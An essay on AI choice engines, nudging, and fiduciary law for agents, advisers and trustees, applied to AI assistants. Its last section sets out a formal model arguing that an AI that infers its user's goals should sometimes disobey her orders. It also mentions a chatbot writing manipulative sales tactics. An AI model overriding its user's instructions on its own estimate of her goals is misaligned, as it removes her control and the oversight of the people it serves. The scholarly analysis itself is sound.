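There is good evidence that the way options are arranged affects what people choose. Besides pension enrolment, Sunstein and Thaler cite car insurance in two US states. New Jersey's standard policy gave drivers no right to sue and was cheaper than Pennsylvania's, which included a full right. Drivers in both states could switch. About 20% of New Jersey drivers switched to the full right, while 75% of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. The effect has limits, as shown by the employees who abandoned a 12% pension contribution.

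The next step, from influence to paternalism, is weaker. Thaler and Sunstein define a policy as paternalistic if someone selects it with the goal of influencing people's choices for their own good. They show that the influence is unavoidable, but not that the goal is. The director could arrange the food to keep the queue moving quickly, which would affect what people eat without aiming at their health. Health may well be the better aim, but she needs a separate reason for choosing it.

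The argument also covers only arrangements that somebody has to make. Thaler and Sunstein would let the director move the desserts to another part of the room, so that diners have to get up again to fetch one. Because she doesn't have to move them, she would need to justify the move by showing that it helps the diners who want to resist dessert more than it inconveniences the rest.

It is also unclear what "better off" means. The 2003 paper proposes measuring it "as objectively as possible", whereas Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008) aims to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The two standards conflict if someone knowingly prefers cake to a longer life, but they can also agree. In a study that the 2003 paper describes, employees saw the likely retirement incomes from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, their colleagues' average choice and their colleagues' median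 choice. Only 20% preferred their own to the median one, so most had chosen badly by their own standards.

When a planner can't measure welfare, Thaler and Sunstein suggest using the arrangement most people would choose if asked, requiring everyone to choose, or using the arrangement the fewest people opt out of. The last method is unreliable, because people also stay in pension plans they haven't noticed joining.

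### What a choice engine would do

A choice engine uses some information about a person and her preferences to recommend one or more options. In *Brave New World?* (2024), Sunstein gives the example of a laptop buyer who wants to pay less than $1,200 and needs eight hours of battery life. For a car, the engine might rank three models as good, better and best, or show a single model marked "Best For You" and reveal others on request. For a pension, an employer could automatically enrol each worker in the plan most likely to improve her well-being, given everything the employer knows about her. Sunstein notes that this needn't be the plan her own choices would point to.

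Sunstein wants the advice to be personal because uniform measures often help the wrong people. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks, for example, can have much less effect on people with poor self-control than on others. The average person in one large sample would also have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. A warning could therefore do more harm than good even if it reduces average consumption.

The main purpose of the engines is to reduce *internalities*, the costs that people impose on their future selves. Sunstein cites a study by Gillingham and colleagues in which car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs, after discounting at 4% a year, only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Suppose an efficient car costs $800 more and saves $250 a year in fuel for ten years. At 4%, the savings are worth about $2,030 today, but these buyers would value them at $325 to $790 and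 choose the less efficient car. An engine could add running costs to each car's price or rank the efficient car first.

The AI would have to know that the buyer was making a mistake before doing either, because some people who turn down the efficient car like the other one more. Sunstein acknowledges that other studies found buyers quite attentive to fuel costs, and that present bias "has to be demonstrated, not simply asserted".

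An engine could be more forceful. A moderately paternalistic one would put obstacles in the way of bad options, such as extra clicks or an "Are you sure?" prompt. A highly paternalistic one would allow only the option it rated best for the user. Sunstein insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, but treats this as a presumption that large internalities (harms people do to their future selves) can overcome. He thinks such harms might justify laws requiring fuel-efficient cars. In one US government estimate, drivers' own fuel savings made up 84% of the $633 billion in benefits from such rules.

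He also suggests that the law might restrict "dominated" options, roughly those that are worse than another option and better in no respect, if it is clear which ones they are. Splitting payments evenly between a 24% card and a 12% card isn't dominated for the woman whose sister co-signed the 12% card, though it looks that way if only interest is counted. A rule that blocked it would make her break her promise.

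Sunstein names three dangers. A choice engine that has only a few facts about each person, such as age and income, may give everyone much the same advice. It may also have biases, including some that humans don't share. Finally, its owner may want to exploit customers. To illustrate the last danger, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it supplied ten techniques, including quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price. He wants governments to update consumer protection law accordingly. Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that illiberal AI already exists, but maintains that choice engines could respect people's autonomy and dignity.

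There is little evidence that such AI would work. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein asked ChatGPT to recommend a large dog and a mid-size car, and was pleased with the answers. But he had told ChatGPT what he wanted, so neither request tested whether it could detect and correct a consumer's mistake.

### Whose judgement counts

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". He illustrates one with a dinner party from *Nudge*. Thaler's guests were filling up on cashew nuts, so he took the bowl away, and they thanked him because they already thought they were eating too many. This meaning respects people's own judgement, but it applies only to those who admit to a problem.

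On the other meaning, a person's judgement is what she would choose with full information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control. This covers many more people, including a man who has eaten fatty food for years and believes his diet is sensible. But an expert, not the man himself, has made that judgement, which Sugden considers plain paternalism.

Sugden suspects, though he offers no data, that few people see themselves as the dinner guests did. He imagines asking a woman why she picks cake over fruit against medical advice. She might say that she can't resist it, but she might equally say that her fat grandparents lived to a great age, that experts keep changing their minds, or that being very old doesn't appeal to her. Only the first answer admits a failure of self-control.

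Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies that the phrase "as judged by themselves" was meant to limit paternalism, not to deny it. A satnav is paternalistic about means, because it is supposed to find a better route than the driver would, but the driver picks the destination. Sunstein thinks that many nudges (his and Thaler's word for steering that leaves people free to choose) work this way, and that many others help people with a weakness they admit to. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, 70% said they did.

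In his reply, also called *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), Sugden points out that the survey question began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge, and that it counted even small problems in any part of life. He suggests instead counting the people who use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900.

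By that test, the answer depends on the activity. Most of the Philippine bank clients offered a locked savings account turned it down, but most of the Americans in the phone experiment kept limits that restricted their use. Few of those Americans had expressed much interest beforehand, so Sugden may be right that people seldom mention the problem unprompted. Sunstein seems right that many people have it and welcome help.

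Sugden's argument is stronger when people have no settled preference. Sunstein describes a woman who is equally happy with a cheap health plan or an expensive one, whichever her employer enrols her in. He concedes that the employer can't use her judgement to choose between them, and would have to investigate her welfare directly or find out what informed people pick for themselves. He adds that her judgement still rules out plans she would dislike. Sugden doubts even that, because her approval could change if someone described the plans differently.

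The woman with two cards could fit either description. If she has said that she wants to clear her debts as cheaply as possible, the assistant can act like a satnav and recommend sending $540 to the 24% card. If she would accept either split, her satisfaction afterwards doesn't show which one was better for her.

### The rational person inside

A choice engine has to estimate what its user would choose if she made no mistakes. Economists who use this standard try to identify people's errors and work out what they would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. The approach assumes that this inner agent has stable preferences that don't depend on how the options are presented.

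They object that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. Without one, removing errors may leave more than one answer. A cafeteria customer who likes both fruit and cake could know all about nutrition, have excellent self-control, and still take whichever comes first, which leaves the director no error to correct.

Sunstein accepts that such customers exist but thinks they are atypical. He argues that in many ordinary cases a nudge changes the choices of misinformed or biased people but not those of informed people, which suggests that the nudge corrects a mistake. Sugden still holds that the idea of a hidden true preference has no psychological basis.

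An assistant can often avoid the dispute. If a user wrongly believes that both her cards charge 12%, the assistant can show her the actual rates and see what she does, without any theory of her inner self. The objection is strongest when the supposed error isn't a false belief. Someone who spends $100 on a weekend away instead of paying off debt may know exactly what it costs her. Calling her choice biased requires a view about how much she ought to care about next year.

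### What a planner would have to know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, apply a similar argument to nudging. To help people by their own standards, a planner must know their true preferences, their biases, and the situations where those biases show up. Without that knowledge, a planner can't conclude that steering them will help, and in many cases steering them will do harm.

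Suppose a user's impatience leads her to save less, but an exaggerated fear of losing her job leads her to save more. The two mistakes cancel out, and she saves $200 a month, the amount she would choose on reflection. An engine that detected only the impatience would push her to save $300 and leave her worse off.

Sunstein replied in *Hayekian Behavioral Economics*. According to Rizzo and Whitman, who disagree with him in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, he wanted to persuade readers that policymakers can now overcome the knowledge problem, or plausibly could. In his writing on AI, Sunstein offers personalisation as a further answer, but he cites Rizzo and Whitman's later book when he warns that engines may know too little about people's tastes and values.

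Part of the objection doesn't apply to an assistant that knows one user well, because it has information that a regulator setting one rule for millions of people lacks. It doesn't have to guess her interest rates from national averages, and it may know the date of her next car payment better than she does.

The AI has less of an advantage in telling mistakes from preferences, because her past payments could reflect either. Her bank account also doesn't show what she would want on reflection, which she may not have worked out herself.

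Unlike Hayek's planner, the assistant can talk to her, and a single question may bring out some of the missing knowledge. But the same closeness makes a dishonest owner more dangerous. A system with records of her overspending late at night could warn her, or it could hold back its most expensive offers until then.

### If the engine works

The other objections concern engines that make mistakes or have bad owners. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a 2026 essay responding to *Liberal AI*, argues that the greatest danger is an engine that works. It draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought people develop judgement by making choices, as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who lets an engine pick her car may get a better car, but she gets no practice in weighing what matters to her. After ten years she could still reject the engine's advice, but she would have little judgement left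 for deciding when to reject it.

The essay adds that the engine defines the ideal chooser whose decisions it is supposed to predict. As a consumer follows its advice, her preferences drift towards its picture of her, so its predictions look increasingly accurate. She would also be less able to notice if a new owner of the engine began to exploit her.

As evidence, the Cosmos Institute cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without it. This shows that help can hinder learning, but not that adults lose skills they already have. The students were also supposed to be learning the material, whereas a borrower may not want to become good at dividing card payments. The UK advice trial was far too short to show a decline in skill.

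In his earlier essay *Misconceptions about nudges*, Sunstein answered related objections by pointing out that many nudges, such as calorie labels and warnings, give people information and so strengthen their ability to choose. That is a good defence of an engine that shows consumers running costs, but not of one that fills in the answer for them.

His other answer is stronger. *Requiring Active Choosing Is A Form of Paternalism* (Sunstein, 2014) argues that people often have good reasons for not wanting to choose, such as being busy or finding the subject confusing. Anyone who makes them choose for their own good is overruling them. An assistant that withheld its help so that users could practise would be forcing them to choose in this way, though the Cosmos essay doesn't propose forcing anyone to choose.

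Sunstein allows that requiring a choice may be right where people need to learn and to develop their own preferences. This suggests that an assistant should divide the work according to which abilities a person would mind losing. She loses little if she forgets how to calculate interest. Deciding how much to save, or whether a promise to her sister is worth $87, is closer to what Mill had in mind. To protect that ability, an assistant should ask her to make those decisions even when it could predict her answer.

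### When the assistant can ask

The cafeteria director has to arrange the food before the customers arrive. An assistant can usually ask its user first, so the need for someone to decide isn't enough to justify a default.

Thaler and Sunstein wrote that an employer who makes every worker choose is still picking an arrangement with its own effects, and that many workers would prefer not to choose. Sunstein later proposed a compromise, "simplified active choosing", in which people can either choose for themselves or accept a default. He admits that some people won't even want to say whether they want to choose, and that something must still happen if they don't reply.

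Asking also has some influence on the choice, because one plan has to come first on the screen and the assistant has to decide whether to mention the $87. But the assistant can keep that influence small by showing both plans in the same format, with their totals and no amounts filled in. The director can't do the same, because her customers will find some food at the front whatever she does.

The claim that influence is unavoidable therefore justifies a default in fewer cases for an AI assistant than in the cafeteria. It still applies when the user hasn't replied by the due date, when the stakes are too small to justify a question, or when she has told the assistant to decide. It doesn't justify steering her on a large sum when the assistant could have asked.

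The assistant could also ask a user once whether she wants to pay as little interest as possible on all her debts, instead of asking about each costly habit. If she says yes, she has chosen the goal, and the assistant only has to work out the payments that meet it. She may not think of her sister's card when she answers, so the assistant should show her the new amounts for each card before it makes the first payment.

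## What the law asks when a client chooses badly

Choice engines are still mostly a proposal, but people have long paid others to look after their money. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide what a human helper should do when a client chooses badly, and their answers depend on the helper's legal role.

Suppose a client has $30,000, nearly all her savings, in a fund that holds shares in thousands of companies. She wants to sell the fund and put all the money into one small drug company because a friend advised it. If the company's only drug fails its trials, she could lose almost all of it. An agent would have to follow her instruction, an investment adviser would usually have to advise against it, and some trustees would have to refuse to hand over the money.

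### Agents

In law, an *agent* is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under her control. Auctioneers and estate agents are examples. An agent is also a *fiduciary*, someone legally bound to act loyally and carefully for another person.

US agency law comes mostly from court decisions. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, has condensed them into numbered rules, many of which appear in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The rules don't bind courts, but judges often rely on them.

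Under section 8.09, an agent must comply with all of the principal's lawful instructions about the work, even foolish ones. If the client told her agent to buy the drug shares and he left the money in the fund because it was safer, he would breach his duty. If the shares then collapsed, she would have no loss to claim for, but he would still have had no right to decide for her.

Section 8.11 of the Restatement also requires him to make a reasonable effort to tell her facts that he knows she would want, or that matter to his work for her. If he has read that the drug's main trial has just failed, he should tell her before he buys. If he is still unwilling to place the order, he can resign. Under agency law, then, he should object and follow the instruction, but never override it.

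Many instructions are vaguer than this. Open Casebook's *Agency*, part of an online law textbook, reproduces section 2.02, on how an agent should interpret instructions. If he knows what the principal meant by her words, he should act on that meaning, even if nobody else would use the words that way. If he doesn't know, he should interpret her words as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context, what he has noticed, and his duty to her. His view of her objectives must also fit what she has told him.

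If the woman with two credit cards had asked a human agent to handle her payments, and he knew she meant "as usual", he would have to keep splitting the money evenly. A reasonable agent who didn't know this would probably ask her, because her habit conflicts with her stated wish to get out of debt cheaply.

An agent may also take the steps that a task requires. If the principal asks an agent to drive a parcel across the country, the agent may buy petrol on her behalf, but not a games console. The limits can be less obvious, as in one of the textbook's examples. A photographer lets her business manager deposit cheques from magazines, and the manager understands that she may not make other agreements. A line on the back of one cheque states that whoever endorses it gives up all claims against the magazine. The manager doesn't believe that the photographer has authorised her to give up claims,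 so she lacks the authority to do so.

The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners' roofers ordered and opened packs of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The court held the homeowners to those terms, because the roofers' authority to buy and install the shingles included authority to accept the terms of sale. A shopping assistant will accept many such terms that its user never reads, and courts may well hold the user to them.

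Agency law also covers outdated instructions. For example, one card's rate might double after the woman has told her agent to split the payments evenly. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead him to conclude that his client would no longer agree to what he is doing. The new rate might be such a circumstance. But even if her old instruction has lapsed, that doesn't automatically allow him to send $540 to the more expensive card. He needs some other basis for doing so, and the easiest way to get one is to contact her.

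Under section 3.10, a principal can also withdraw an agent's authority whatever the two of them agreed, except when the authority mainly protects someone else's interest, such as a lender's. A user who asked a human agent in January to hold her to a plan in March could therefore dismiss the agent for trying to do so.

### Advisers and brokers

In the United States, professional investment advisers have a duty to do more than follow their clients' instructions. *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is the most detailed official account of what they owe their clients. It was issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets.

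An adviser's duties of care and loyalty require him to serve the client's best interest without putting his own ahead of hers. The SEC ties this standard to the client's own objectives, so it does not permit the adviser to do whatever he thinks wise. The SEC quotes a legal scholar who wrote that a fiduciary must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends".

He therefore has to find out what those goals are. For an ordinary client, he must make reasonable inquiries about her finances, her goals, her investment experience and how well she understands money. He should usually update this information if, for example, she retires or her marital status changes. He must also look into an investment well enough that he doesn't base his advice on seriously inaccurate or incomplete information.

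If the client needs the $30,000 for a house deposit in two years, an adviser could hardly recommend the drug shares. If she had $3 million and wanted to risk 1% of it on a long shot, he might be able to recommend them. The SEC's examples are similar. Buying a share with borrowed money may be wrong for a cautious client even where buying it outright is fine.

The SEC also says that an adviser doesn't meet his duty by recommending the cheapest investment without considering anything else about the client. An assistant that always recommended the cheapest option, without asking whether the user had other aims, would fall short of this standard even if that default suited most people.

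The duty mainly governs what an adviser recommends and what he does with money he controls. If the client keeps the final decision and still wants the drug shares after hearing the adviser's objections, he can generally place the order or decline to. She can't waive his whole duty, but they can agree on a narrower service, such as a single financial plan with no later monitoring.

Brokers, who buy and sell investments for customers, have a lighter duty. Under the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a broker must act in an ordinary customer's best interest when he recommends something to her. The rule doesn't apply to orders she places on her own initiative, and he needn't refuse one that contradicts his recommendation. If he advised her on Monday to stay in the fund, he could still buy the drug shares for her on Tuesday at her request.

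The line between taking an order and making a recommendation is unclear. The SEC considers whether a message could reasonably be seen as a "call to action", and the more a firm tailors a message to one client, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. An app that only provides a "buy" button is probably taking orders, while one that suggests the client put their bonus into drug shares is probably making a recommendation.

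Even a broker's silence can count as a recommendation. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a small-firm guide to the rule of the same name, explains that a broker has no general duty to monitor a customer's account. But if he agrees to review it every three months and then proposes no change, he has implicitly recommended that she keep what she has, and he must be able to defend that recommendation.

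This would be a demanding rule for an assistant that constantly watches its user's accounts. If the assistant's provider had promised to review her card payments every month, each month it said nothing would count as advice to keep the even split. But the rule covers investments, not card payments, so for now this is only an analogy.

### Trustees

A trustee holds property for someone else's benefit. Unlike an agent, he takes his instructions from the document that created the trust. The person who created the trust, the *settlor*, is often dead, and the person who benefits may have no power to direct the trustee.

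Suppose the client's father left her the $30,000 in his will, to be held by a trustee until she turns 30. She is 24 and wants it now to buy the drug shares. In much of the United States, the trustee would have to refuse.

The leading case is *Claflin v. Claflin*, decided by the highest court in Massachusetts in 1889. A father had left part of his estate in trust for his son, with $10,000 payable at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest at 30. After turning 21, the son sued to get everything at once. Nobody else had a claim to his share, but the court refused because the father could attach lawful conditions to his gift. It reasoned that the son was less likely to spend the money while the trustees held it. He could still sell his right to the later payments, so the trust made it harder for him to waste the money but didn't prevent it.

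English courts had decided the opposite in *Saunders v Vautier* in 1841. A man had left East India Company shares in trust for Daniel Vautier, with the dividends to build up until Vautier turned 25. Vautier asked for everything at 21, and the court gave it to him. Under the English rule, an adult who is entitled to all the property in a trust can end it, even if the person who set it up wanted otherwise. Under English law, the client could therefore collect her $30,000 at 24 and buy the shares.

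The American rule protects the settlor's plan, not people from their own bad choices. Unless the will let him pay early, the trustee would also have to refuse if the beneficiary wanted the money for a very good purpose, such as paying off a credit card that charges 24% interest. If she had set up the trust herself, for her benefit alone, she could usually end it, even in the United States. American law therefore gives her father's plan for her money more force than it gives a similar plan of her own.

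An AI assistant rarely has anyone in the settlor's position. A parent would come close if they paid into a 19-year-old's account and set rules for the assistant that manages it. The provider would have to decide in advance whether the assistant takes instructions from the parent or the child, and tell both of them.

Political theorists use the word *trustee* more loosely, for a representative who judges what is best for the people she represents. They contrast her with a *delegate*, who does what they would do. An agent in law is closer to a delegate. The trustees in *Claflin* didn't quite fit either description, because they carried out the father's judgement of what was best for his son.

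### Pension savers who say nothing

Many employees never choose how to invest their pension contributions. US law allows the people who run a plan to put that money into an approved default investment. Under section 2550.404c-5 of the federal pension regulations (Department of Labor, 2010), they are then not liable for losses that result from using the default.

The regulation achieves this by treating an employee who gave no instruction as if she had controlled the investment. This legal fiction is meant to settle who bears the loss, and it doesn't require anyone to believe she likes the default.

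The protection applies only if she had the chance to choose. She must also get a notice that an average member of the plan could understand, usually at least 30 days before the first investment, and another every year. She must be able to move her money at least once every three months, with no fee for moving it during the first 90 days. The people who run the plan remain liable if they choose or monitor the default carelessly.

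An approved default can be a fund whose investments become less risky as its members age, a fund with a fixed balance of shares and bonds, or a professionally managed account. It generally can't put an employee's savings into her employer's shares, but it needn't take account of her attitude to risk. Under the regulation, then, a default must be sound but may suit some employees badly, provided they can leave it.

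An employee who gives an instruction is treated differently. In one of the department's examples, a man tells the bank that runs his plan to put his whole account into a fund that holds only shares. The fund falls while bonds hold steady. The bank isn't liable for his failure to diversify, and it had no obligation to advise him. But if the bank had managed the fund badly by filling it with a few highly speculative shares, it would be liable for the resulting losses.

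Few plans offer the shares of a single drug company. If one did and the client chose those shares, the people running the plan could follow her instruction without warning her, but an agent who knew about the failed trial would have to warn her first.

The standard for an acceptable default may soon change. In March 2026, the Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) proposed a way for the people who run plans to show that they have prudently chosen investments, including funds that hold alternative assets such as private equity. The proposal also covers default investments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor’s Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment* (2026). Alternative assets are often expensive and hard to sell, and employees who ignore their pension would be the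 least likely to notice if their default fund began to buy them.

### Suggestions for groups of similar customers

The UK recently created a service called *targeted support*, which offers more than general information but less than personal advice. The regulator, the FCA, estimates in *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) that about 23 million people are poorly served by the existing market for advice and guidance. Firms could apply for permission from 2 March 2026, and the rules took effect on 6 April.

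Under the FCA's *COBS 9B Targeted support* (2026), a firm first defines a group of people in the same situation, such as those with far more cash than they need for emergencies. It then lists the characteristics someone must have to belong to the group and those that would rule them out. Finally, it prepares one suggestion for the whole group, for example to move some of the cash into a low-cost fund. The firm must have good reason to think the suggestion is suitable for anyone in the group.

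A firm making this suggestion would be wise to exclude people with expensive card debt, since they would do better to repay it. If the woman with two cards applied, the firm should consider designing another suggestion for people like her, or direct her to a free guidance service.

The firm must tell each customer which characteristics it used and that it hasn't fully considered her circumstances. She can opt out of the service at any time. The firm cannot make some suggestions, including combining several pensions and buying certain high-risk investments.

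A customer may also ask for something that contradicts the suggestion. The FCA asks firms to consider her best interests and give her enough opportunity to understand and assess her options, but it doesn't tell them to refuse. For the client who wants the drug shares, this could mean a clear warning and some time to think before the firm places the order.

AI assistants may not fit the regime well. A firm must not make a suggestion if it has, or should have, information indicating that it may not suit a particular customer. It also must not define its groups in so much detail that they amount to a full review of someone's circumstances. An assistant with two years of a user's transactions will often have information indicating that a group suggestion may not suit that user. To use that information properly, its provider might need permission to give full advice.

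Few firms were ready when the regime began. Panayi (2026) reports in *'Slow start' expected for targeted support as rules go live* that only 19 firms were using the regulator's help with applications in January. The insurer Royal London was among the first to get approval.

| Helper | The client asks for the drug shares | The client says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tells her what he knows, then buys them | Does only what he reasonably thinks she has already asked for |
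| US investment adviser | Advises against them unless they fit her objectives | Keeps reviewing her investments if the service includes that |
| US broker | Can place the order, even against his own recommendation | Has no general duty to watch her account |
| Trustee, *Claflin* rule | Refuses to pay her early | Follows the settlor's terms |
| Trustee, English rule | Pays her if she is an adult entitled to everything | Follows the settlor's terms |
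| US pension plan | Follows her choice if the plan offers it | Uses an approved default after giving notice |
| UK firm offering targeted support | Gives her a fair chance to understand her options first | Can make a suggestion, but she has to act on it |

Of these helpers, only the trustee under the *Claflin* rule may replace a client's clear choice with his own. The others differ mainly in how much they must do before following it. A broker who takes an unsolicited order has to do very little, while an adviser has to learn about her life and tell her what he thinks.

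The special rules for advisers, brokers, pensions and targeted support mostly concern investments. They would not normally cover a company that only arranges card payments. The woman with two cards would have to rely on agency law, if it applies to her assistant, and on general consumer law, such as the ban on deceptive claims that US regulators enforced against the savings app Digit.

### Duties for AI assistants

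An AI assistant can't be an agent in the legal sense, because agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and software isn't a legal person. Any duties would fall on the company that provides the assistant, which is a legal person. US law already works this way for automated investment advice. The SEC's 2019 interpretation applies in full to "robo-advisers", so a firm can't escape its duties to clients by having software give the advice.

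Outside investment advice, it is less clear whether a company that provides an assistant has agreed to act for the user or has only sold her a tool. A spreadsheet company doesn't become her agent when she uses its product to plan her repayments. A company that offers to run her finances and can move her money looks much more like an agent, but it may deny being one in its terms of service.

Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, wants to set a clearer standard. *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, which it published in 2026, has nine principles, each with criteria for testing products. One, a duty of loyalty, requires a product to put the consumer's financial interest ahead of the company's revenue or its partners' profits. A "duty of vigor" goes further by requiring the product to work actively for her, for instance by telling her about her legal rights when a lender turns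 her down. Another principle is that she stays in control even when AI acts for her.

The standard is voluntary, so its influence depends on companies wanting a good rating. But it addresses a gap in banks' existing checks on their models. Banks test whether a model is accurate and whether it endangers the bank, but a model could pass both tests and still be very good at getting customers to pay more.

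Consumer Reports describes a survey of more than 4,000 US adults in which only about a third were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, and 15% with an agent applying for credit for them. The answers are about imagined situations, so they don't show how people would treat an assistant that had worked well for a year. But they suggest that a company shouldn't assume its users have agreed to either action.

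Consumer Reports has also worked with Stanford researchers on Loyal Agents, a project that tries to turn the legal duties of human agents into rules and tests for AI systems. It regards its work with researchers at Stanford and Princeton as evidence that this is technically possible. In its view, a company that builds an assistant to serve the company's own interests is making a commercial choice and can't blame the technology.

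Legal scholars are less sure that the old rules will carry over easily. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt uses agency law to identify risks, such as an assistant that knows things its user doesn't or has wide discretion over her affairs. But he doubts that usual remedies like incentives, monitoring and penalties will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

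An agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, focuses on this limit and argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse instructions to break the law, as a human agent should. This protects other people from the user more than it protects her from herself. Buying shares in a drug company on a friend's tip is legal, so an assistant that followed only this principle would buy them for her.

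Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that someone entitled to use an online service should ordinarily be able to use it through an AI agent she has authorised. They reason that the agent claims no right of its own and is only her means of exercising a right she already has. They would let a website restrict such agents only to prevent concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means.

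US law may be moving the other way. Pattison and colleagues describe an early ruling in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. The ruling suggests that an agent may need permission from the website as well as from its user. If courts adopt that test, banks will have a stronger legal basis for refusing to let outside agents move customers' money.

The argument from delegation also bears on disobedience. If an assistant is only the user's means of exercising her own rights, it is hard to see where it would get the authority to overrule her. But Pattison and colleagues also hope that agents will serve the goals people endorse on reflection, rather than whatever keeps them clicking. An assistant can serve those goals and still respect her authority if it shows her what she seems to want on reflection and then lets her decide. If it overrides her instruction based on its own estimate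 of what she wants, it is no longer just her means of exercising a right.

### Loyalty, care and the client's own mistakes

Much of this work centres on loyalty, but critics can object that disloyalty isn't the main problem when people choose badly. Loyalty rules stop a helper from enriching himself or his friends at the client's expense. They would forbid an assistant from recommending a card because the issuer paid it a commission. But an assistant with no ties to any card issuer could send $300 to each of the woman's cards every month and still be loyal to her. Likewise, no disloyal helper persuaded the client to buy the drug shares.

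Fiduciaries also owe a duty of care. An adviser has to learn what his client wants and check whether a plan serves it, and an agent has to work as competently as other agents would in similar circumstances. An assistant that can see both interest rates, and has read that the woman wants to get out of debt cheaply, should notice that the even split will cost her $87 and tell her. Saying nothing would be careless, though not disloyal. Comparing two rates takes almost no computation, so a court might expect more of an assistant here than of a busy human bookkeeper.

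The reply works well for mistakes that come from ignorance, but it is much weaker when the client understands the risk. If the adviser has explained that the drug may fail and she still wants to gamble, he has been careful, even though she may lose $30,000. Care requires him to make sure she knows what she is doing, but it doesn't entitle him to stop her.

A client can also limit how much her agent tells her. The duty to inform in section 8.11 is subject to the principal's wishes, so if the woman with two cards says she has heard enough about cheaper plans, a human agent may stop mentioning them, at least until one of the rates changes.

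A duty of care must also define the client's interest. The SEC's interpretation defines it by her own objectives. Consumer Reports' duty of loyalty refers to her *financial* interest, which is easier to test but narrower. If the woman splits her payments evenly because of a promise to her sister, she would be $87 better off breaking it. An assistant built on that duty of loyalty alone might keep pressing her to do so, and only the separate principle of consumer control would clearly require it to stop.

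Enforcement is another weakness, because nobody will sue over $87. If a million users each lose that amount because a company never built a simple comparison into its assistant, the total is $87 million, but each user still has little reason to complain or even to find out. Regulators or independent testers would have to look for such losses, and the tests that Consumer Reports proposes could help them.

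A company can often limit its duty of care by limiting what it agrees to do. A broker who only takes orders needn't comment on them, and an adviser who sells a single plan needn't monitor what happens afterward. An assistant's provider could state in its terms that it carries out payments and gives no advice. It could then argue that it needn't mention the $87, even though its software read every statement. Lawmakers could respond by tying the duty to the information the assistant can access. A provider whose software can read both interest rates would then have to mention a costly difference at least once, whatever its terms of service said.

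## A formal model of when a machine should disobey

Under agency law, a human helper should follow a lawful instruction even if it is foolish. Computer scientists have asked whether a machine that does the same serves its owner well. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this question mathematically. In the model, a person gives orders to a robot, meaning any autonomous system, and some of her orders are mistakes. The robot can learn her goals from her orders and can choose to disobey them.

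### Orders as evidence

Each action open to the robot has a list of features, φ, which are numbers describing its results, such as the interest it saves. The person's goals are a list of weights, θ, one for each feature. An action's value to her is the weighted sum:

value of action *a* = θ₁φ₁(*a*) + θ₂φ₂(*a*) + …

The robot's only aim is to make this value as high as possible, but it doesn't know the weights. It has to estimate them from her orders, which follow a rule that allows for mistakes:

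probability of ordering *a* ∝ exp(value of *a* ÷ β)

The number β measures how error-prone she is. If it is close to zero, she nearly always orders the best action, and if it is very large, she orders almost at random. In between, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

For example, balance matching costs the borrower who divides £1,000 among three debts about £7.60 more in interest next month than paying the highest rate first. If she has only these two options and cares only about interest, she orders the cheaper one 82% of the time when β is £5 and 59% when it is £20.

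Milli and colleagues compare two kinds of robot. One does whatever the person orders. The other estimates θ from all her orders so far and takes the best action according to that estimate, a method that researchers call *inverse reinforcement learning*. A robot's *obedience* is the probability that it does what she ordered. Its *autonomy advantage*, Δ, is what she gains on average when it uses its own judgement:

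Δ = average of (value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action)

For the robot that always obeys, Δ is exactly zero.

### How inference beats obedience

The central theorem is that Δ is never negative for a robot that reasons correctly from correct assumptions, and is zero only if the robot always ends up obeying. The proof is that obeying is always one of the robot's options, so a robot that picks the option with the highest expected value does at least as well on average as one that always obeys.

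In the illustration, once the robot has learned that the borrower cares only about interest, it pays the highest-rate debt first every month, including the 18% of months in which she orders balance matching. That saves her about £1.40 a month on average. If β were £20, she would make more mistakes, and the robot would save her about £3.10. But her orders would be weaker evidence of her goals, so the robot would take longer to learn them. Simulations by Milli and colleagues show the same pattern.

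The robot must sometimes disobey to gain anything for her. As its estimate improves, it follows her orders only when they are the best ones, which is 82% of the time in the illustration. Milli and colleagues also prove that if the person ever makes a mistake, the best possible robot will sometimes disobey.

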